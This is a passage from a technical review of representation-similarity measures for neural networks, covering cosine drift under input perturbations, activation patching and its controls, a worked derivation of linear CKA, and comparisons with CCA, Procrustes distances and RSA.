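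Measuring divergence in the model's predictions instead of its activations does not help much. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) changed the names or number formats in 677 GSM8K problems and decoded each layer's activation with the model's output matrix, a method called the logit lens. In Mistral-7B, the clean and altered predictions diverged 1.7 times as much at layer 4 when the answer became wrong as when it stayed correct, and 9.9 times as much at the last layer. But the first layer at which the top prediction differed, and the share of later layers at which the divergence grew, predicted failure with AUCs of only 0.54 to 0.68 across three models.

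Cosine drift tracked behaviour much better in a simpler setting. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* trained small transformers with attention but no MLPs to continue number sequences, then corrupted some of the numbers. In the ten-layer model, the cosine between the corrupted and clean activations stayed near 0.95 when the model predicted the right number, and fell to about 0.40 by the final layer when it failed. Cosine predicted failure with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.95, even among sequences with the same share of corrupted numbers. Holding that share fixed matters because heavier corruption raises both drift and the failure rate, so drift could otherwise predict failure just by reflecting the amount of corruption.

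The same study tested five pretrained language models of 1 to 32 billion parameters on science questions, commonsense questions and reading comprehension. Deleting or replacing words in the reading passages still produced more late-layer drift when the model failed than when it succeeded. Successes and failures often had similar cosines when the passages contained misspellings or irrelevant sentences, and more generally on the other two tasks. A linear probe trained on the full corrupted activation predicted success or failure better than the cosine did.

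Even at the first layer, such a probe had a mean AUC of 0.78. It needs no clean copy of the prompt, so it could flag risky inputs before the model answers. This AUC pools different levels of corruption, so it may partly reflect severity and is not directly comparable with the 0.80 to 0.95 above. The probe also has thousands of weights to fit, whereas the cosine is a single number. The probe's advantage shows that the activations contain information about failure that the angle leaves out, but it does not show that the model uses that information.

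### Kinds of perturbation and different models

Wani and colleagues argue that vision-language models can keep the same answer even when their representations change substantially. In Qwen3-VL-2B, drawing text on an image caused 78% as much drift as replacing the image with an unrelated one, but changed the model's answer in only 19.2% of trials.

The mean drift of 0.180 includes trials where the answer changed, but those trials can't account for all of it. If the unchanged trials had no drift, the changed ones would need to average 0.94, about four times the distance between unrelated images. However, the drift may partly reflect the wording of freely generated text, whereas the answers come from scoring fixed options.

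The last token of the multiple-choice prompt gives a cleaner comparison, because the model has not yet generated anything there. Converting the paper's cosines at that token into drift gives:

| Change to the image | Mean drift | Answers changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shifting | 0.005 | 6.2% |
| Padding or cropping | 0.005 | 6.5% |
| Scaling | 0.007 | 7.9% |
| Scaling and padding | 0.008 | 8.0% |
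| Rotation | 0.024 | 12.2% |
| Text overlay | 0.082 | 19.2% |

Within one model, at one token position, the six kinds of perturbation fell in the same order whether ranked by mean drift or by the share of answers they changed. Drift rose sixteenfold across them, while the share of changed answers only tripled. Averaging probably helps, because it removes much of the variation between inputs that makes drift a poor predictor of individual failures.

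Comparisons between models are less reliable. Labiosa and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5 on three further kinds of typo: inserted characters, swapped characters and neighbouring-key errors. Llama-3 had four to five times as much drift at the last layer (0.066 to 0.105, against 0.016 to 0.023), yet it kept 87% to 90% of the answers it had got right on clean problems, while Phi-3.5 kept only 60% to 72%. Some of the gap in drift may arise because each model's vectors share an offset that differs between the two models, which these raw cosines don't correct for. Even so, ranking the models by raw drift would have wrongly identified Llama-3 as the more fragile one.

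Wani and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Gemma-3. The 12-billion-parameter version had more drift than the 4-billion one, and text overlays changed more of its answers (32% compared with 20%). So a model with more drift than another may be either more or less robust.

### Padding, average shifts and matched differences

Aleksandrov and colleagues studied perturbations meant to improve behaviour. They adapted Gemma 2 2B to label abusive online comments, using prefix tuning, prompt tuning (learned vectors added at the input) and an automatic search for better text instructions.

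At layer 18, mean drift from the original prompt was 0.170 for prompt tuning, 0.098 for the rewritten instructions and 0.039 for the padding placebo. The padding caused 40% as much drift as the rewritten instructions, but it lowered the score while the instructions improved it.

Other geometric measures did not separate the placebo, padding, from the adaptations either. With the average shift removed, the remaining movement had an effective rank of about 500 for padding and 476 to 573 for the adaptations. A probe trained under the original prompt lost accuracy under both padding and the adaptations. Retraining the probe on the adapted activations restored most of its accuracy, so those activations still contained the label information in a different form.

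The researchers then tested whether the shift in activations caused the improvement. They averaged the shift over many inputs and added it to the activations of the unadapted model. For prefix tuning, this recovered 1.9% of the improvement in score, the same as a random vector of equal length. The added shifts were only 5% to 20% as long as the activation, far smaller than the real shift, so they might have been too small. But adding the full average shift at the last layer made performance worse than adding none. Adding the average at every generated token worked best, recovering 7% to 10% of the improvement.

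Transferring the difference for each input separately worked much better. For a source condition S and a target condition T, the researchers added h_T − h_S to the source activation at the last prompt token of layer 20, out of 26 layers. They measured the result by

R = 1 − Σ KL(p_T ‖ p_patched) / Σ KL(p_T ‖ p_S)

where p is the distribution over the next token, the sums run over inputs, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal. R is 1 if the patched model matches the target exactly and 0 if the patch does not help. It was 0.92 between the rewritten instructions and prompt tuning, and 0.83 between the instructions and prefix tuning.

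High values are expected here because the patch replaces the whole activation with the target's (h_S + (h_T − h_S) = h_T), and only a few layers remain before the output. The result shows that the last token's activation carries most of the difference between conditions, but it doesn't show which part of the drift matters. It also covers only the first generated token.

In one follow-up experiment, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of learned features, to transfer only the 128 features that changed most. This gave R values of 0.69 and 0.54. In another, they trained an affine map to predict each input's shift from the unadapted activation alone. Applying this map throughout generation recovered 89% of the gain from prompt tuning and 79% of the gain from prefix tuning. A trained constant shift gave no gain for either method, so the useful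 part of the shift depends on the input.

### Why movement and behaviour come apart

Suppose a layer's activation is (10, 3, 0.5), and the model answers "yes" if the third coordinate is positive and "no" otherwise. Changing the activation to (10, −3, 0.5) gives a drift of 0.165 but does not change the answer. Changing it to (10, 3, −0.5) gives a drift of only 0.005 but reverses the answer. This happens because cosine drift weights every direction equally, while the rest of the network is more sensitive to some directions than to others.

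More generally, let g be the logit of some token, which is its score before the model converts scores into probabilities. For a small displacement δ of the activation,

change in g ≈ ∇g · δ = ‖∇g‖ ‖δ‖ cos φ

where ∇g is the gradient of the logit with respect to the activation and φ is the angle between the gradient and the displacement. Drift depends on δ but contains no information about φ. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with any fixed direction. A displacement along the gradient therefore has about 64 times the effect of a random one of the same length.

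Near the output, very few directions in an activation can affect behaviour. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026) analyses questions with four possible answers. The final activation affects the choice only through the directions that the output matrix assigns to the four answer tokens. These directions span at most 4 dimensions, while the activation can turn in 2,047 to 4,095. A perturbation orthogonal to all four directions leaves the four logits unchanged.

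Activations can also move in some directions with little effect on predictions over the full vocabulary. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes directions in the residual stream that the output matrix maps to nearly zero, although they account for a substantial part of the activation vector's length. Some features in these directions still affect how spread out the model's predictions are. One likely route is the final normalisation, which shrinks the other components of the vector when these grow.

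It is less clear whether earlier layers also have many unread directions. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, use the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to an activation. If Jv = 0 for a direction v, a small move along v doesn't change the logits, to first order. In two models, they took vectors that shift the tone of the output, for example towards politeness, and found that adding random vectors at right angles to them barely changed the measured tone.

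This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a random vector would mostly miss the few directions that control politeness even if every direction affected something else. The paper also uses the covariance of the activations to estimate how many directions later layers don't use, but covariance only measures how much the activations vary along each direction.

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports contrary evidence from experiments that perturbed activations about an eighth of the way through several models and measured the change in the next-token distribution. Perturbing the bulk of the residual stream had 50 to 1,000 times the effect of perturbing narrow subspaces closely tied to prediction. The bulk has thousands of dimensions, so its total effect is weak evidence about any single direction. Later layers also partly repaired the damage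 to the narrow subspaces. It would therefore be wrong to treat all other directions as unused at an early layer, because small changes across many of them can add up.

The linear approximation also fails for large perturbations. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* moved activations from their clean to their corrupted values in four steps and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the gradient's prediction. The prediction was close for both successes and failures a quarter of the way along. In the last layers, the error at the full displacement was six to eight times as large for failures as for successes. This may partly follow from how the groups are defined, because a failure is a case where the output changed a lot. Still, a gradient measured at the clean activation can mispredict the effects of the movements that matter most.

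### What drift can establish, and with which controls

If a perturbation leaves the activations at some layer unchanged at every token position, in both direction and length, everything after that layer is unchanged too. Drift can therefore rule out a change in behaviour, though it can't prove one, and it can show the first layer that a perturbation reaches. Measuring it takes little compute, since it needs only one run on each version of the input. Its profile over the layers also seems to be stable across tasks. Labiosa and colleagues found correlations above 0.95 between the profiles for three different tasks, in both models they checked. This makes drift useful for describing how a perturbation spreads and for choosing where to run tests that need more compute.

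To support a claim about behaviour, drift should be compared with that of a placebo that matches the perturbation in everything except the property of interest. Wani and colleagues overlaid images with boxes containing statements such as "Answer is X", which changed 19.2% of answers. Random strings in the same boxes changed 6.4%, and empty boxes 4.3%, so most of the effect came from the text's content rather than from covering part of the image. Measuring the drift for each placebo in the same way would show how much of the drift is specific to the statements.

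A norm-matched random shift tests whether the direction of a movement matters or only its size. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) sets the size relative to the activation h by computing

h′ = h + c‖h‖d̂

where d̂ is a direction of length 1 and c is the chosen fraction. Without this scaling, the same raw vector would be a large push in one model and a small one in another. The paper requires a claimed direction to raise the target's probability relative to a control concept, the control's direction to reverse this, and random directions to do neither.

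Requiring random directions to have no effect may be too strict. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) pushed models from one language to another and found that random shifts usually had much less effect than shifts along the language direction, but they still moved some larger Qwen models noticeably towards English. In Labiosa and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-14B, patching in random noise repaired 20.5% of the failed answers. It is better to report the effect of random shifts and how far the effect of the real shift exceeds it. A shift taken from a different input would be a stricter control, because random vectors mostly miss the directions along which activations normally vary.

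Random shifts can also show how much drift a layer tolerates. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) replaces an activation h with

h̃ = ‖h‖(αĥ + √(1 − α²) û)

where ĥ is the direction of h and û is a random direction at a right angle to it. The paper uses this to check that successful patches depend on the content of the activation. Since h̃ has the same length as h and a cosine of α with it, its drift is exactly 1 − α. Lowering α step by step would therefore show how often a given amount of random drift changes the answer. If a real perturbation with the same drift changes many more answers, its direction matters.

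Patching comes closest to showing that a particular movement caused a change in behaviour, but the procedure itself needs checking. Han and colleagues repaired 43 of 60 broken answers by patching single layers in Llama-3-8B, but only 3 of 60 in Mistral-7B and none in Qwen2.5-7B. They conclude that the damage in Mistral and Qwen is spread over many layers, but both models also failed Labiosa and colleagues' all-layer check, so patching may work poorly on them.

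A patch can also produce a combination of activations that never occurs in normal use, and the output may then change for reasons unrelated to the original perturbation. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, flags such cases by their Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation lies from the mean relative to the usual variation in each direction. Its default threshold of 2 seems far too low for a wide layer, because a typical sample from a normal distribution in p dimensions lies at a distance of about √p, or 64 for 4,096 units. Setting the threshold from the distances of held-out clean activations would avoid flagging ordinary ones.

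## Linear CKA, step by step

Linear CKA (centered kernel alignment) can compare two separately trained models, which cosine drift can't do because it requires shared coordinates. CKA requires only that the rows of two activation matrices, X and Y, correspond to the same n inputs. It measures how well the similarities between inputs in X agree with those in Y, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012) defined CKA as a way to choose kernels, which are functions that rate how alike two inputs are. Kornblith and colleagues applied it to neural networks, mostly with the inner product as the kernel. With that kernel, CKA is the same as the RV coefficient, which statisticians had known since 1976.

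### Building the score

Four inputs are enough to work through the whole calculation. Let three features take these values on them:

a = (1, 1, −1, −1), b = (1, −1, 1, −1), c = (1, −1, −1, 1)

The features a, b and c each have mean zero, and the inner product of any two is zero, so they are uncorrelated. Let X have the columns 3a and b, and let Y have the columns 3a and c. The two representations share their larger feature, 3a, but their smaller features, b and c, are uncorrelated.

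The first step is to centre the columns of both matrices. Here the column means are already zero, but Cortes and colleagues give an example where skipping this step matters. Half of the inputs sit at −1 with one label, the other half sit at +1 with the other label, and the kernel adds the equivalent of a unit whose activation is always 1. Without centring, the alignment between representation and labels is 0.707, even though an input's position determines its label. Centring removes the constant unit and raises the alignment to 1.

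The second step is to form the Gram matrices XXᵀ and YYᵀ. The row for input 1 is 10, 8, −8, −10 in XXᵀ and 10, 8, −10, −8 in YYᵀ. Swapping b for c makes input 1 slightly more like input 4 and slightly less like input 3.

Next, we multiply the two Gram matrices entry by entry and add up the results. Row 1 gives 100 + 64 + 80 + 80 = 324, and each of the other rows gives the same, for a total of 1,296. Dividing by (n − 1)² gives the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which here is 1,296/9 = 144. *Measuring statistical dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt norms* (Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues, 2005) proposed HSIC as a criterion for whether two sets of variables are independent. With inner products as the kernel, HSIC equals the sum of the squared covariances between every unit of X and every unit of Y, so it detects only linear relations. For example, b is the product of a and c on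 every input, but the linear HSIC between b alone and the pair [a, c] is 0. Some other kernels can detect nonlinear relations like this one.

HSIC grows with the scale of the activations, so the last step divides by the values that each representation has with itself:

CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(X, Y) / √(HSIC(X, X) · HSIC(Y, Y))

The factors of (n − 1)² cancel. The squared entries of each Gram matrix add up to 1,312, so CKA = 1,296/1,312 = 0.988.

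If we write out each centred Gram matrix as a list of n² numbers, CKA is the cosine between the two lists. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes it this way. CKA is 1 when the centred Gram matrices are proportional, so all distances between inputs agree up to one overall scale. It is 0 when no unit of one representation correlates with any unit of the other.

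Some papers vary this recipe. Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), who maintain a software library of similarity measures, count at least 12 variations of CKA. For example, *StructLens* (2026) compares the layers of a language model using an HSIC estimate corrected for the finite number of inputs. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper names both the kernel and the HSIC estimator.

### The same score from units instead of inputs

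We can get the same number without forming a Gram matrix at all:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Here X and Y are centred, and ‖M‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. YᵀX contains the inner product of each unit of Y with each unit of X. In the example, its only nonzero entry is 3a · 3a = 36, so ‖YᵀX‖² = 36² = 1,296. XᵀX and YᵀY both have 36 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each has a norm of √1,312.

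The two forms agree because of a property of the trace, which is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Multiplying two symmetric matrices entry by entry and adding up gives the trace of their matrix product, and that trace stays the same when the first factor moves to the end:

tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = tr(XᵀYYᵀX) = ‖YᵀX‖²

Since the last expression is a sum of squares, CKA can't be negative. Google's *Demo code for "Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited"* (2019) computes CKA with both forms on 100 random inputs, with ten units in each representation, and gets 0.55761 with each.

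Neither form requires X and Y to have the same width. If the widths differ, both Gram matrices are still n × n, and YᵀX is rectangular. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) relies on this to compare activations from 11 points in every transformer layer, since the activations can differ in width. It computes CKA between all pairs of points, and a 32-layer model has 352 points and 61,776 pairs.

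The choice between the two forms is a matter of cost. For a single comparison between two layers of 4,096 units, the approximate figures are:

| Inputs | Form | Entries in each matrix | Multiplications |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | Gram matrices | 1 million | 8 billion |
| 1,000 | Units | 17 million | 50 billion |
| 75,804 | Gram matrices | 5.7 billion | 47 trillion |
| 75,804 | Units | 17 million | 3.8 trillion |

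The larger number of inputs is the number of tokens in Kornblith and colleagues' translation experiment. Using Gram matrices takes less computation when there are fewer inputs than units, and the unit form takes less when there are many more inputs than units. Gram matrices are also better for comparing many layers, because we form each layer's matrix once and every further comparison takes only n² multiplications. The unit form needs a new YᵀX for every pair of layers.

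### Why high-variance directions dominate

A third way of writing CKA makes it clear which parts of a representation count most. Let uᵢ be the eigenvectors of the centred XXᵀ, and λᵢ its eigenvalues. Each uᵢ is a pattern of values across the inputs, and λᵢ is proportional to the variance of X along the corresponding direction. With vⱼ and κⱼ as the eigenvectors and eigenvalues for Y,

CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ κⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / √(Σᵢ λᵢ² · Σⱼ κⱼ²)

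A pattern that both representations share is therefore weighted in proportion to its variance in one multiplied by its variance in the other. In the example, the eigenvalues are 36 for the large feature and 4 for the small one. Agreement on the large feature contributes 36² = 1,296, and agreement on the small one would have added 4² = 16. So the small feature gets about 1% of the weight, although it accounts for 10% of the variance.

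If we shrink the large feature and compare [a, b] with [a, c], CKA drops to 16/32 = 0.5. Yet Y has lost the same feature in both comparisons. Suppose a label depends only on b. A linear probe could read it perfectly from either version of X, but no linear probe could classify all four inputs correctly from either version of Y, whether CKA is 0.988 or 0.5. (A nonlinear classifier could do it by multiplying a and c.)

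With more features, CKA can stay high despite much larger changes. For example, a representation might have one feature of variance 9 and nine features of variance 1, all uncorrelated. If we replace the nine small features with unrelated ones of the same variance, half of the total variance is new, but CKA is still 81/90 = 0.90.

The weighting can also make CKA low when one representation contains everything in the other. Adding a large feature to [a, b] to make [a, b, 3c] leaves a and b intact, but CKA between the two is only 0.16. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that when the addition is strong, high-dimensional noise, CKA with the original falls to at most about √(k/n), where k is the number of dimensions the original occupies and n is the number of inputs. For k = 10 and n = 1,000, that is 0.1.

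High-variance directions also dominate CKA in trained networks. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) tracked CKA through the layers of LLaMA-2 chat models and found sharp drops at a few layers. Changes in the top three principal components (the directions of greatest variance) closely followed this pattern, while changes in the top ten did not. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024), researchers adjusted an artificial dataset to raise its similarity to recordings of neural activity. The dataset captured the recordings' highest-variance component first, while the similarity score was still low. When the researchers replaced the recordings with random numbers that had the same variances, the dataset captured the components in almost the same order, so the order depended much more on variance than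 on content.

This weighting is reasonable if high-variance directions are also the important ones. But in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) stitched two image classifiers together through linear maps limited to 4, 8 or 16 dimensions, and maps trained on the task worked better than maps fitted to preserve as much variance as possible. Some of the directions the network needed were therefore not the highest-variance ones.

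### CKA and cosine drift on the same perturbed activations

We can compute both measures for a clean and a perturbed run of the same model. Cosine drift compares each input's representation with its own clean version, whereas CKA compares the similarities between inputs in the clean run with those in the perturbed run. The table shows five changes to the representation [a, b], whose rows are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1).

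| Change | Mean cosine drift | CKA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add (2, 0) to every input | 0.55 | 1 |
| Rotate every input by 90° | 1 | 1 |
| Double every input | 0 | 1 |
| Triple the first input only | 0 | 0.77 |
| Replace b with c | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A common shift or rotation moves each input's vector but leaves the distances between vectors unchanged, so CKA stays at 1. Rescaling each vector by a different positive factor changes those distances and can lower CKA, even though every vector keeps its direction.

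Adding the same vector to every activation can change a model's output but leaves CKA unchanged. CKA can also change when activations change only in length, even if the next layer's RMSNorm removes that change. Unlike drift, which has a separate value for each input, CKA gives one value for the whole set, so it can't identify which inputs moved.

*The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) shows that if E is a small change in the centred activations, 1 − CKA is at most about 2‖E‖²/‖XᵀX‖. Halving the change therefore cuts both 1 − CKA and cosine drift to about a quarter, so a CKA of 0.99 can correspond to a sizeable change in the activations.

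Usama and Chang computed both CKA and cosine on activations from 17 language models. They gave each model the same 100 questions with and without 20 system prompts, the instructions that come before a user's message. The two measures had a correlation of only 0.03. They computed cosine between whole activation matrices flattened into vectors, and expected it to miss the relations between tokens. CKA's centring may also contribute to the disagreement, since it removes any shift that a prompt adds to every token.

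That possibility also affects Usama and Chang's main conclusion, that the models register safety instructions without deeply acting on them. They counted a layer as changed if its average CKA fell below 0.95. In the 14 smaller models, instructions to adopt a persona changed 50% of layers on average. Safety instructions changed only 7%, about as many as near-empty prompts such as "You are an AI." But a linear probe could identify the type of prompt from the difference between the activations with and without the prompt, with at least 85% accuracy at every layer.

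CKA alone can't support this conclusion. If a safety instruction adds roughly the same vector to every token, CKA stays near 1 however much that vector affects the output. Such a shift is plausible, since Usama and Chang cite work in which a single direction in activation space controls whether a model refuses a request. Measuring the average displacement at each layer would test for it.

### The layer-matching test

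CKA became popular largely because of one experiment. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks (CNNs), a common type of image classifier, with identical architectures but different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another. A good index should match each layer to the one at the same depth, so they counted how often this happened.

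They compared CKA with linear regression, which predicts the units of one layer from those of the other, and with canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the combinations of units in the two layers that correlate most strongly. They also tested two variants of CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA, that reduce the influence of low-variance directions. They later repeated the test on ten transformer encoders trained for translation, using activations from four positions within each of 12 sublayers.

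| Index | Correct matches, CNNs | Correct matches, transformers (range over the four positions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6–95.6% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9–83.7% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% | 84.7–90.8% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87.0–96.1% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% | 87.8–95.3% |
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% | 85.3–94.9% |

On the CNNs, linear HSIC scored only 22.2%, so CKA's success there depended heavily on the final normalisation step. CKA lost most of its advantage on the transformers, where it beat plain CCA at one of the four positions and lost to it at the other three.

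Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, object that the comparison was unfair to the flexible methods. Regression and CCA fit many weights, and Kornblith and colleagues scored them on the same inputs used for fitting. These methods could therefore overfit and find strong relations between any two wide layers, which would hide the real differences between layers. Cross-validation would have avoided this by scoring the fit on held-out inputs.

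This explanation is plausible given the sizes of the layers and the dataset. The first layers of the CNNs have 16 channels on a 32 × 32 grid, or 16,384 units if flattened, and the training set has 50,000 images. A regression on that many random, unrelated predictors would explain about a third of the variance. The translation experiment had more inputs and much narrower layers, and CCA did well there.

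Avitan and Golan also describe a later test by another team, which involved identifying the architecture that produced a set of activations. When the correct architecture was among the candidates, CKA always ranked it first, while cross-validated regression identified most but not all architectures. When the correct architecture was missing, regression was somewhat less likely than CKA to choose a model from the wrong family, such as a transformer instead of a CNN. CKA therefore still does well at recognising the same architecture, but the gap between 99.3% and 45.4% probably overstates its advantage over regression.

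Both tests depend only on which candidate scores highest. A matching layer could have the highest score with a CKA of 0.6 or 0.99, so CKA's success in these tests doesn't show how to interpret a particular value.

### Reading a layer-by-layer heatmap

Researchers usually present CKA as a heatmap, where the colour of each cell gives the CKA between the row's layer and the column's layer. If both axes list the layers of one network, the heatmap is symmetric and its diagonal is exactly 1. Neither is generally true for two different networks, and the most useful thing to check then is where the highest value in each row falls. *Beyond Neural Incompatibility* (2025) compares Llama-2 chat models of different sizes on programming problems and finds the highest values close to the main diagonal, which means that layers in one model are most similar to layers at a similar relative depth in the other.

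A bright square on the diagonal marks a run of layers whose high-variance directions barely change. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the layers of a CNN to make it eight times as deep, and more than half of its layers then closely resembled the last one. To check whether those layers were useful, they trained a probe on each layer, and its accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network. The full network was also less accurate than a version twice as deep as the original (91.3% against 94.8%). The probe was necessary because CKA can also be near 1 when layers change small but important features. In transformers, a bright band along the diagonal is weak evidence that the layers are redundant, because the residual stream makes such a band likely anyway.

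Stripes and checkerboards often come from the architecture. In a 62-layer network with residual connections, Kornblith and colleagues found that activations taken just after each addition to the residual stream resembled one another, while activations from inside the blocks did not. In their translation models, the alternation between attention and MLP sublayers appears as a checkerboard. Plotting each kind of activation separately makes any trend with depth easier to see.

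One axis of the map can show something other than layers. Usama and Chang plot layers against system prompts, and each cell compares one layer with and without one prompt. The diagonal of this map has no special meaning. A dark band marks a group of layers where the prompts rearrange the tokens' representations most.

Two heatmaps are comparable only if the rows of their activation matrices represent the same things. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) gives each token its own row, while *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) averages each text's token activations into one row. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* uses the similarities between layers to decide which ones to merge when compressing a language model. It uses cosine similarity by default and switches to CKA when cosine similarity doesn't produce a usable grouping, which shows that the two measures can group the same model's layers differently.

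A bright cell also doesn't show which features the two layers share, as *Unraveling Syntax* points out. Kornblith and colleagues investigate this by multiplying each eigenvector of XXᵀ by YYᵀ. If Y contains the same pattern at a similar strength, the result points in nearly the same direction as the eigenvector and has a length close to its eigenvalue. For two image classifiers trained on ten classes, this was true only of the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. In the 64-unit layer just before the output, the two networks shared about ten dimensions.

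## Other indices and what each one ignores

Researchers have proposed more than thirty similarity indices besides linear CKA. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) sort most of them into those that fit a mapping between the units of two representations and those that compare the relations between inputs within each representation. The differences are easiest to see on the four inputs from the previous section, where X has columns 3a and b, and Y has columns 3a and c. X and Y share their large feature, their small features are uncorrelated, and the linear CKA between X and Y is 0.988.

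### Canonical correlation and linear regression

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of X's units and the weighted sum of Y's units that correlate most strongly across the inputs. It then finds the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until the narrower representation has no dimensions left. Researchers average the resulting correlations ρ₁, ρ₂, …, either directly or after squaring. In the example, 3a matches 3a perfectly and b has no match, so the correlations are 1 and 0, and both averages are 0.5.

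CCA ignores every invertible linear map, because such a map doesn't change which weighted sums can be formed from the neurons. The score would still be 0.5 if the shared feature were a thousand times larger. This makes CCA useful for testing whether two layers contain the same linearly readable features, but it counts a direction of faint noise as much as the largest feature. Once the width reaches the number of inputs, CCA gives full-rank representations a perfect score whatever they contain.

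Kornblith and colleagues show how close CCA is to CKA. In the notation of the previous section, with p as the smaller of the two widths,

mean squared CCA = Σᵢⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / p

CCA is the CKA formula with every eigenvalue set to 1. CKA is therefore a kind of CCA that weights each match by the variance of the matched directions.

Three other methods fall between these extremes:

- Singular vector CCA (SVCCA), which Raghu and colleagues proposed in 2017, first discards low-variance principal components as noise, usually keeping enough to explain 99% of the variance. The result depends on this threshold. In the example, 3a explains 90% of the variance, so a 99% threshold keeps both features and gives 0.5, while a 90% threshold keeps only 3a and gives 1.
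- Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the correlations but gives more weight to those whose weighted sums account for more of X's activations.
- Linear regression predicts X's units from Y's and reports R², the share of X's variance that the prediction explains.

The large feature has three times the standard deviation of the small one. CCA weights the two features 1:1, PWCCA 3:1, regression 9:1 and CKA 81:1. Their scores for the same pair of representations are therefore 0.50, 0.75, 0.90 and 0.988.

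PWCCA and regression are also asymmetric. In regression, Y = [a, b, 3c] predicts X = [a, b] perfectly, but X explains only 18% of the variance in Y. The asymmetry is useful for checking whether one layer contains everything in another, which a symmetric index can't show. Kornblith and colleagues added the scores from the two directions to get a single score per pair of layers.

### Procrustes and shape distances

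Orthogonal Procrustes rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the distance that remains:

d(X, Y)² = min ‖X − YQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗

The minimum is over all rotations Q, including reflections, and ‖M‖∗ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. If the widths differ, we can pad the narrower matrix with zeros. Centring the columns makes the distance ignore translation, and scaling both matrices to length 1 makes it ignore uniform scaling. With both steps, the best achievable cosine between the two matrices is

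‖XᵀY‖∗ / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖)

which is 0.90 in the example. CKA adds up the squares of the same singular values, so it depends more heavily on the largest ones.

Papers don't always scale representations to the same length before comparing them. *Platonic representation of foundation machine learning interatomic potentials*, a study of models that predict forces between atoms, uses 1 minus the ratio of the squared Procrustes distance to the sum of the two centred representations' squared lengths. It interprets a high score as agreement up to rotation and scaling. Without that scaling to equal length, however, a centred representation and a doubled copy of itself score 0.8 instead of 1.

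*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) extends Procrustes into a family of distances by changing which transformations the fit may use. Allowing only permutations gives a distance that depends on the axes, which makes sense inside an MLP, where individual units have their own roles. Another option is to whiten the representations first, rescaling all directions to equal variance. Procrustes then gives the mean canonical correlation, just as CKA on whitened representations of equal width gives the mean squared canonical correlation.

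These distances are metrics, so they are symmetric, are zero only for representations that count as equivalent, and satisfy the triangle inequality. The distance from X to Z is therefore never greater than the distance from X to Y plus the distance from Y to Z. Clustering methods often rely on this inequality, because otherwise X and Z could both be close to Y and still be far from each other. Williams and colleagues used their metrics to analyse a database of 432,000 networks.

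One minus CKA is not a metric, because it violates the triangle inequality. For example, CKA is 0.707 between a single feature a and the pair [a, b], 0.707 between [a, b] and b, and 0 between a and b. The distances from a to [a, b] and from [a, b] to b therefore add up to 0.586, but the distance from a to b is 1. The arccosine of CKA fixes this, giving distances of 45°, 45° and 90°. CKA is the cosine between two centred Gram matrices, so its arccosine is the angle between them, which is the length of the shortest path between their directions on a unit sphere. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) instead uses the distance between the two Gram matrices themselves.

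### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed it in 2008 for comparing brain recordings with each other and with models. To apply it, we compute the dissimilarity between every pair of inputs in each representation and then compare the two lists of dissimilarities.

RSA's invariances depend on both the dissimilarity measure and the method of comparing dissimilarities. Euclidean distances don't change under rotation or translation. The original version used the Pearson correlation between activation vectors, which subtracts each vector's mean over its units and so is not invariant to rotation. It then compared the dissimilarities using Spearman correlation, which depends only on their ranks.

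The second choice matters a great deal in the example. The squared distances from input 1 to inputs 2, 3 and 4 are 4, 36 and 40 in X, and 4, 40 and 36 in Y. Over all six pairs of inputs, the two lists of squared distances have a cosine of 0.995 and a Pearson correlation of 0.98, but a Spearman correlation of only 0.50. The Spearman correlation is lower because it uses only ranks, and exchanging 36 and 40 changes the ranks of four of the six pairs even though it hardly changes the distances.

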